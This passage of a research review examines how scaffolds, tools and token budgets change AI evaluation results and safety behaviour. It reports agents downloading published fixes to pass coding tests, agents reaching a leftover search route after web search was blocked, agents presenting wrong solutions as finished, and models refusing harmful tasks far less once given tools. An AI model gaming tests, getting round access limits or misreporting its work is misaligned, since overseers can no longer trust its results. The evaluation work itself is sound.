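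Most of their evidence comes from public leaderboards and company reports, which rarely include reruns. The restriction to comparable models also explains much of their result, because models of nearly equal ability differ little by definition. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers a wider spread of ability. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, it reports a gap of 0.451 between the strongest and weakest models and 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds, a ratio of 5.2. Both findings can be right, because a scaffold can decide the ranking of two similar models and still matter much less than a new generation of models. For someone overseeing changes to one approved system, the 9.5-point improvement with the same weights is more useful than the ranking.

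Changing the scaffold can also affect a model's consistency more than its best performance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 AI research tasks, with three attempts at each. Changing the scaffold changed each model's best-of-three score by at most 0.035, but raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's average score by up to 0.055. This difference matters for misuse because someone who can try several times may need only one success.

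### Large gains on other tasks

The result that contrasts most sharply with METR's comes from the same model and the same product. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. In December 2025, the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42 percent in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78 percent in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors raised the Claude Code score to 95 percent. Even with only 45 tasks, a 36-point gap is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, 51 percent to 42, a difference of only four tasks.

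METR compared Claude Code with a simple loop that already worked well for Opus 4.5, whereas CORE-Agent apparently suited the model badly. The gain from a new scaffold depends as much on the old scaffold as on the new one, so testing a model in a poor scaffold leaves more room for unexpected gains later.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two more structured scaffolds on general research questions. In one, the model acts as planner, actor and rater in turn. In the other, it writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Five models each attempted 139 questions three times, and the questions required web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 percent of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner-actor-rater scaffold.

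That 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, varied by only 6 points across the three scaffolds. Some of the 28 points may also come from the tools, because Opus's gap was between ReAct and the two structured scaffolds, and ReAct had a web browser but lacked the search tool and text editor that both of the others had. Starace had also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so the separate planning step may have supplied thinking that the models would normally do themselves.

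*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested four scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. All four used the Codex program. The baseline told the model to continue until it had finished. The second changed only that instruction, telling the model to stop and report whenever it was unsure, and a script then told it to continue. The third added a script that restarted lost games. The fourth, designed for ARC-AGI-3, sorted observations by level and attempt and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked. None gave the model extra rules or solutions. The table shows the results at the second-highest reasoning effort, with cost in millions of tokens weighted roughly by price.

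| Scaffold | GPT-5.5: score (%) | GPT-5.5: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: score (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.5 | 16.1 | 70.8 | 16.3 |
| Stop and report | 52.4 | 20.2 | 77.3 | 16.6 |
| Stop and report, with scripted restarts | 61.4 | 45.5 | 84.6 | 18.4 |
| Designed for ARC-AGI-3 | 71.1 | 63.6 | 92.2 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.5 in the specialized scaffold scored about the same as its successor in the baseline, 71.1 percent against 70.8. On these games, changing the scaffold therefore helped about as much as upgrading the model, but it used about four times as many tokens. The specialized scaffold's advantage narrowed as performance improved, but at maximum effort GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 97.9 percent with it, against 89.6 in the baseline. Rodionov did not hold inference compute equal across the scaffolds, so some of the gain may come from the extra tokens.

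Prompts alone can have large effects too. In an experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions for a smaller model that composed poems, using a limited number of ratings to learn what a hidden judge liked. The researchers told it that near-perfect scores were possible and advised it to try very different ideas. They also changed the scaffold so that whenever the agent submitted its work, a fresh copy took over with its files and a summary. Together these changes roughly doubled the final score, however many ratings were allowed. With GPT-5.5, the sentence about near-perfect scores alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412. The gain came partly from added information, because that sentence states a true fact about the task that an ordinary user may not know.

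A scaffold that intercepted every submission and simply told the model to work harder was less effective. In 13 of 15 runs, the model eventually replied that it had run out of useful ideas or already had the best solution, with more than half of its ratings unused on average.

### Adding and removing tools

Few of these experiments change one tool at a time, but the available results suggest that the number of tools matters little for coding. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. Both times, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved stayed within one of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a full set of tools for reading, editing and searching files with a command line alone. The full set improved the results of models that were poor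 at writing commands, but models that were good at it did about as well with the command line alone, at a much lower cost.

These results are consistent with *EngTrace*, where a Python interpreter had a small effect on engineering problems. They are limited, however, because the agents always kept some means of doing the work.

Giving an agent fewer tools sometimes improves its performance. Zhang and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel that cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 percent. They also give one of the few figures for adding a single search tool. A subagent that searches code added 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro for several models. Both figures are second-hand, and a 2-point gain is small enough to need reruns before anyone relies on it.

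### Search, retrieval and memory

Access to outside information can affect results much more than a different way of editing files. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71 percent of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access. Fan and colleagues left out web search for the same reason. Downloading the fix is cheating in a test of programming skill, but someone who wants a working repair, or a working recipe for something dangerous, does not care whether the system devised it or found it. A capability test that blocks the internet to keep its questions fair may therefore understate what the same model can do with a browser.

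Web access is also hard to block completely. Rodionov switched off web search in Codex and restricted its network connections, but a second search route remained open through the program's app connections. Agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs, and Rodionov excluded every block of results containing such an attempt.

Retrieval from a fixed set of documents has shown mixed effects. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports tests of four models on 156 cases involving a bank's conduct rules. One Qwen model decided 82.1 percent correctly when it could reach the policy only through search, and 93.6 percent in a scaffold with a reviewer. A newer DeepSeek model showed no detectable difference between scaffolds. The results show that a model may not use information well even when it can search for it. The scores measure compliance with rules, and because the experiment compares ways of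 supplying a policy, it does not show what a model gains from documents it would otherwise lack.

Fan and colleagues found the same with an agent's own notes. To save space, their scaffold moved old tool results out of the prompt and into storage, where the model could retrieve them. The models rarely did, and the option did not improve accuracy. Removing old material did help when the context window was small, mainly because the agent no longer ran out of context mid-task.

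More experience can lower an agent's score. Rodionov gave agents seven practice mazes before the scored one. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores in both scaffolds tested, but it helped GPT-5.6 Sol at one effort setting and had mixed effects at a higher one.

### Why the results differ

Scaffolds can help stronger models less, and one reason is that developers now train into their models much of what early scaffolds supplied. Fan and colleagues found that a planning tool raised the success rate of weaker models but mainly saved money with stronger ones, by cutting redundant checks. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, and Epoch AI also reports larger effects for weaker models. In Starace's results, however, Opus 4.7 gained more from structure on the harder questions than the smaller Claude models did, so it would be unsafe to assume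 that scaffold gains will fade as models improve.

Training can also make a model work better in one scaffold than in others. The CORE-Bench team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. They also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. If a developer trains a model for a scaffold that it releases later, a test in a different scaffold could miss abilities already in the weights.

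The effect also depends on the kind of task. Rodionov's instruction to stop and report raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and effort setting, but on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points. A plausible explanation is that a coding agent can already tell from error messages and failed tests when to reconsider, whereas an agent playing an unfamiliar game gets fewer such signals.

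Benchmarks of autonomous work can also miss differences that matter to someone working with the agent. In Vats and Golev's tests, Goose, OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode had similar success rates but failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions as finished, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A user could recover much more easily when an agent stopped than when it submitted a wrong solution as finished.

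A scaffold can also raise the score by using more inference compute. Triframe calls the model several times for each action, and Rodionov's specialized scaffold used nearly seven times as many weighted tokens as the baseline with GPT-5.5 at the lower of its two effort settings. But extra compute cannot explain every gain. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 scored much higher in Claude Code, where the run cost $87, than in CORE-Agent, where it cost over $150. In Starace's experiment, ReAct made the most tool calls on the harder questions and still did worst with Opus. To measure what a control program contributes by itself, an evaluator has to hold both the weights and the token budget constant, as METR did in its 2026 comparison.

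## Experiments that raise the inference budget

The simplest way to improve a system without changing its weights is to let it work for longer. The operator raises a limit on tokens, time or the number of attempts and leaves the scaffold and tools unchanged. Evaluators measure the effect by giving a system a very large budget and recording how its success rate grows as it uses more of that budget. Many of the largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and most of those concern computer security.

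### One long run or many short ones

A system can use extra compute serially or in parallel. Serial use extends one run, so the agent can check its work, find mistakes and try something else. When a run produces more text than the model can read at once, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Parallel use starts several separate runs on the same task and keeps the best result.

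Evaluators write the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, as in the earlier example of the median function. A system with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^20).

A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts. This is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. Tests can show whether a program works, but picking the best of twenty medical answers may take a doctor. The calculation also requires the success rate on a single task, whereas benchmarks report an average over many. A model that always solves the same 5 percent of tasks and never solves the rest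 also averages 5 percent, but twenty attempts would not raise its score.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) uses parallel attempts as a baseline for judging long runs. Its tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, have continuous scores, so the best of *n* independent attempts can be compared with the best of *m*. Each of the *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the batch of *n* wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), or at odds of *n* to *m*. On the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, its advantage is 400 log₁₀(*n*/*m*) points. Ten times as many attempts therefore add 400 points, whatever the task. An agent that gains more than this from a tenfold longer run is building on its earlier work, while one that gains less would do better to start afresh.

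The four agents tested, among them Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, worked on 14 problems in sessions of up to 100 million tokens, and all four kept improving to the end. Several improved faster than the 400-point rate early on, but across all 14 problems combined, every agent had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On a packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points (winning about 82 percent of comparisons) and ten short sessions by 355 points (about 89 percent). A token limit on each run therefore does little to restrain an operator who may start any number of runs.

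### The log-linear curve

In many agent tests, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If *s*(B) is the success rate with budget B, and *d* is the gain per doubling, then

*s*(B) = *s*(B₀) + *d* × log₂(B/B₀)

*Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the same form for pass@k, with a different slope for each way of spending the tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, gives a hypothetical example in which a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. The 25-fold larger budget is log₂ 25 = 4.64 doublings, so the 25-point gain averages about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the model would need another 3.7 doublings, for a total of about 660 million tokens, to reach 50 percent.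 Equal gains require exponentially more tokens, and the trend must flatten before 100 percent.

Splitting the same token budget into parallel attempts could do much better or much worse than one long run. Fifty million tokens allow 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success on every task, at least one would succeed 72 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one long run. If the model could only ever solve the same 5 percent of tasks at that length, the success rate would stay at 5 percent. An evaluator has to run each task several times to find out which case applies.

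*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) explains the straight line by looking at individual tasks. Successful runs on a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success stays low and then climbs steeply within a narrow range of budgets. If runs were just independent retries, successes would be spread over a much wider range. The steep climb comes at a different budget for each task, so the average over many tasks is smooth. This average can mislead a regulator worried about one dangerous task, because doubling the budget might add 5 points to a benchmark score while taking the model from almost never succeeding at that task to almost always succeeding.

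In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model running on local hardware passed 1 of 48 attempts at building circuit simulations with a budget of 115,000 output tokens, because it used up the budget before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. The energy used per solved task fell by a factor of at least eight, because failed attempts had used almost all the energy under the smaller budget.

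### Cyber tasks and cyber ranges

For the March 2026 study, AISI worked with the security company Irregular. Each tested models released in and before November 2025 on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the agent loop. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models kept improving at large budgets, while older ones improved less. Earlier models had often lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, so a larger budget had mostly led to more failures.

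An average run at AISI's limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Most of Irregular's runs cost up to $20, and runs on a few of the hardest challenges approached $100. These costs add up for an evaluator who must repeat many tasks many times, but they would hardly deter someone with a single target. AISI acknowledged that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

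AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a long chain of steps. One range was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other was a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. The gains were roughly log-linear, and AISI observed no plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

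Newer models still improved results more than larger budgets did. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, a nearly sixfold increase over 18 months. On the industrial system, even the most recent models in the study averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps despite a large budget.

A later analysis qualifies the finding of no plateau. It covered five models on the corporate network, including some newer ones. Three were still improving appreciably at 100 million tokens, and the other two had leveled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently stopped improving because it could get no further, whereas Claude Mythos Preview already completed most of the steps.

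### Seven benchmarks under similar conditions

That analysis is part of a larger AISI paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models in one plain scaffold on five benchmarks outside security, and added AISI's existing results for two cyber benchmarks. They used compaction and let a model submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the rest they told it only that the answer had been saved.

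The table shows the averages for the five benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions from many disciplines, FrontierMath contains very hard math problems, and HealthBench grades medical advice against criteria written by physicians. Where other evaluators use a range of budgets, the gain is relative to the top of that range. The last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter runs that together have the same budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

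| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) | One run (%) | Ten runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |

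The uncertainty in each of the two large gains is nearly as large as the gain itself, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software engineering gains are small partly because other evaluators already use large token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 summary of the same research program, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering performance by about 25 percent. Most of that improvement occurs at token budgets that public tests of these benchmarks already cover. But all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, by at least 1 point per tenfold increase, and so were all ten models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks at 50 million.

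HealthBench shows the clearest plateau. Every model leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger barely raised scores. A plausible reason is that a model answering a medical question without tools has no way to check its answer, whereas a programming agent can run its code. But the plateau applies to one long run. Across ten separate runs, at least one answer scored above the study's median on 78.4 percent of the questions, though someone would still have to identify that answer.

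The same result shows that the pass@k formula can be badly wrong when applied to an average success rate. If every question had a 50 percent chance of a good answer, at least one of ten attempts would almost always be good. The measured figure was 78.4 percent because the models answered some questions well nearly every time and others hardly ever.

For coding and mathematics, ten runs helped much less, and only when each had enough tokens to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget was worthwhile only above about 23 million tokens in total. Splitting also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, three of the most recent models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This fits the pattern that Liu and colleagues found at larger budgets, where an agent benefits first from continuing a run and later from starting a new one.

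Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting further answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each was right, and 9.3 when it did not. The second figure is generous because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run with any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. An attacker probing a real system gets feedback automatically, since each attempt either works or fails, but a student asking for the answer to an exam question usually gets none.

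McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive model generations on reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs). Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, reliability on five and efficiency on four. Newer models therefore differed from older ones mainly in what they could do with a large budget, and a test at a small budget can miss much of that difference.

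### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the time that skilled people need for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is approximately a power law:

tokens needed = *c* × (human time)^*α*, with *α* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and the estimates of human time are rough. For example, AISI first estimated that the corporate network range would take an expert 14 hours, and later about 20.

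The power law explains why a token cap affects the longest tasks first. Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person one hour, and that *α* is 1. A half-hour task would then need 500,000 tokens and a three-hour task 3 million, so a cap of 2.5 million would affect only the three-hour task. The agent would fail that task even if it could have finished it with more tokens, and its score would be the same as if it didn't know how to do it. On the corporate network range, no model AISI tested finished all 32 steps with a budget below 30 million tokens.

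The time horizon is especially sensitive to the token cap because it depends on success at long tasks. AISI estimated horizons at an 80 percent success rate, a stricter standard than the usual 50 percent. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and for one other recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

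These six- and sevenfold increases are large, but if tokens had been the only limit, a budget 20 times larger would have extended the horizon at least 20-fold under the power law. The models must have failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons.

The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. With so few failures, there is little evidence of where success would begin to decline, and the true horizon could be considerably longer or somewhat shorter.

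The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that doubled every five months at the smaller budget would double about every three months at the larger. AISI attributes the difference to newer models making better use of extra tokens. However, the trend is based on only a few models, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

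Ruiloba Portilla did not see the same acceleration in public benchmark scores, where the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Those scores come mostly from science and mathematics questions, which give a model fewer chances to test its work than AISI's cyber tasks do, so each finding may be correct for its own kind of task.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap to track progress. Without it, success rates would be so high that the horizon could not be calculated, and results for successive models would be harder to compare. The cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but the resulting score would be a poor basis for approving a product that users can run with twenty times as many tokens.

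### Tests in which extra budget added little

Until recently, performance usually plateaued as the inference budget grew. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that most models in METR's first time horizon study stopped improving far below their token limits. When METR later gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times the budget in Claude Code, its time horizon barely changed, which shows that a capable recent model can also plateau on software tasks.

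*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a plateau. AI safety institutes and other government bodies, including those of the UK, the European Union and Australia, tested two unnamed open models. The models attempted 40 professional-level security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark, ten times each. Returns had diminished before 1 million tokens on both benchmarks, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million changed little.

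One of the two models hit the token limit in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but the larger budget hardly raised its success rate. It tended to repeat itself, and in 55 percent of its Intercode attempts, its reasoning at some point nearly duplicated the previous step. The other model usually gave up early. Running out of tokens is therefore weak evidence that an agent needed more of them, and the only reliable check is to test it with a higher limit.

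Parallel attempts could still raise scores despite the plateau. On Intercode, one model had mixed results across attempts on 57 percent of the puzzles and the other on 49 percent, so repeating those puzzles would have considerably raised the chance of at least one success. Faults in the test environment also held scores down, including blocked downloads and missing files that no token budget could restore. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 13 percent of the other's.

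In *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), raising agents' spending limits had different effects on their offensive and defensive performance. The offensive tasks were the Cybench puzzles, and the defensive exercise required agents to search recorded network data and reconstruct what an intruder did. On the offensive puzzles, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded 76.1 percent of the time with $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent with $2.10. On the defensive exercise, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent, although it made about 500 more tool calls.

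The best defensive agent was not the most expensive either. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9 percent, and its runs cost $28.80 in total. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort scored 81.4 percent and cost $64.57. DeepSeek v4 Flash made more than seven times as many tool calls as Opus 4.8 and scored lower than both. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that choosing searches well mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The exercise is old and public, and some models could answer part of it without tools, so the ranking may partly reflect what they remembered from training. This affects the comparison between models more than the test of doubling one model's budget.

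Extra time can also help a model apply skills it already has without giving it new ones. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on attacks against encryption methods, most of them weakened for the test, and raised its time limit from 2 hours to 16. Successes in the first tier rose from 42 to 47 out of 49. In the second tier, the number of distinct methods broken rose from 61 to 75, with 57 individual tasks changing from failure to success and 12 from success to failure. *CryptanalysisBench* attributes the improvement to more time for building and running attacks, and reports no sign of new cryptanalytic ability. Another 386 tasks failed at both limits, many because they would have required an infeasible amount of computation.

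The distinction between time and ability matters less for a safety assessment than for science, because a user who gets a working result after 16 hours has it whether the model needed a new idea or only time to finish. The distinction is mainly useful for prediction, since a system that lacks the necessary ability will probably plateau again at the next budget.

### Choosing and reporting a test budget

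A plateau can reflect a real limit on capability, or it can come from a cap on turns, a poor compaction method or a broken test environment. AISI is therefore developing "minimum informative budgets", which involve raising the budget until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks. A low score at that point is evidence of low capability, at least with the scaffold tested, while a low score on a curve that is still rising gives only a lower bound.

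Irregular proposed a different guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It tends to be high at small budgets, where almost every attempt fails, then falls, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest. This minimum is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but finding the hardest tasks a model can do can require a larger budget. In AISI's example, the success rate is 5 percent at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million. The smaller budget would use 40 million tokens per success and the larger up to 167 million, though the larger one reaches tasks that the smaller may never solve.

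Testing at large budgets is expensive, but shorter runs may provide some of the same information. Jorgensen and colleagues' full evaluation required five runs on each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion tokens for each model. Cutting runs off at 1 million tokens, 20 runs were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. It was much harder to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is often the more important question for dangerous capabilities.

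Most of the curves described here come from long runs that the evaluators scored afterward at smaller budgets. A task counts as solved at 5 million tokens if the run had succeeded by then. In a July 2026 review of capability measures, METR (2026) points out that this matches a real 5-million-token test only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit. An agent told it has a day may plan differently from one told it has a week. In the circuit simulation tests, the stated limit seemed to matter little. The agent passed 4 of 4 attempts when the instructions still gave the old limit of 115,000 tokens but the software allowed 230,000. Four attempts are too few to show whether the same is true of other agents.

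Published scores often omit the budget. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 papers, company announcements and leaderboards that reported results on their five main benchmarks. Forty-two gave no token budget, and 34 did not give the number of runs per task. Other limits can matter just as much. For instance, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can find and repair flaws in real software, lets an agent retry a failed step until it reaches a preset limit on cost or time.

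The number of attempts can greatly change a score. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a security model, notes that OpenAI's reports on its GPT-5 series give cyber results as pass@12 from 16 runs, without the token budget for each task. By the usual method of estimating pass@12, a task that a model solves once in 16 runs counts as 75 percent solved, because 12 runs picked at random from the 16 include the successful one three times out of four. A company testing for dangerous capabilities has good reason to report such a figure as an upper estimate. But a regulator comparing it with a single-attempt score from another company, or from an earlier version of the same product, would see a large improvement even if the only difference was the number of attempts.

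## Experiments on whether safe behaviour survives a change of scaffold

A new configuration can also change how a model tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. An upgrade that doesn't change the weights leaves that training in place, but the training may have a different effect once the model has tools, other models to work with or more time. Researchers check this by repeating a safety test on the same weights in different configurations.

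### Six models in four configurations

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The October 2026 revision analyzes 60,112 scored answers to 2,617 questions. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt. In the second, another copy of the model criticized the first answer, and the first copy could then revise it once. In the third, called "map-reduce", one call split the question into parts, separate worker calls answered the parts without seeing the original question, and a final call, which did see it, combined their answers.

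The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The sycophancy questions test whether a model agrees with an opinion the user has expressed. The last set, from XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes 125 harmful requests that a model should refuse with 375 harmless ones that it should answer. The table gives the share of safe answers when the model is called directly and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

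| Benchmark | Direct (%) | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8 | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5 | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras set a 2-point margin for counting two configurations as equivalent. On average, ReAct and the critic both fall within it. But the critic's average combines a gain on TruthfulQA with a larger loss on BBQ, mostly from excess caution. BBQ accuracy rose from 96.8 to 98.6 percent on ambiguous passages, where the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, and fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on passages that contained the answer.

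The wording of the critic's instructions probably matters more than the extra calls. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and made the review instructions more insistent. Strong warnings about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Strong warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. With the mildest instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points.

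The effect also varied greatly between models. Map-reduce lowered the overall score of Opus 4.6 by 15.5 points and DeepSeek's by 15.1, but left Gemini and Llama 4 slightly above their direct scores. On the sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent. The average over all models barely changed, so it would have been a poor predictor of either model's result.

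### How much came from the format of the test

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras therefore ran a version that gave every worker the options, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, a recovery of 29 of the 32 lost safe answers, or 91 percent. The recovery was 66 percent for DeepSeek, 63 percent for Mistral, 40 percent for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. Lost options therefore account for much of the drop on these two benchmarks in most models. However, the new version also told the workers to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery.

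A separate experiment put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ, and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 9.2 points. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, but Opus 4.6 overtook it in open-ended form, rising from 42.1 to 75.0 percent. These gaps include a difference in scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones.

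Gringras also calculated that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the scaffold explained 0.5 percent. This gap is weak evidence that scaffolds are harmless. The benchmarks define safety differently and start from very different baselines, which inflates their share. A scaffold that helps one model and harms another also contributes little to an average effect. Even so, DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points across the four configurations.

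Most of these questions do not test willingness to do harm. Gringras originally included TruthfulQA, which shows the largest drop, as a control that scaffolds should not affect. The XSTest and OR-Bench set comes closest to testing that willingness, but its gain under map-reduce is partly misleading. GPT-5.2 improved by refusing 37.1 percent of harmless requests instead of 57.1, but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2 percent instead of 94.4. None of the scaffolds could access anything outside the prompt, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool at all. Gringras also built the test software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when that model was excluded.

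### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

Larger changes appear when the model can act on a harmful request. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks under different conditions. In plain chat, the models refused 73 to nearly 100 percent of the tasks. When they had the relevant tools and an instruction to carry out the task, the refusal rate fell in every model. It fell by 15.5 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B and by 84.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94 percent to 10 percent.

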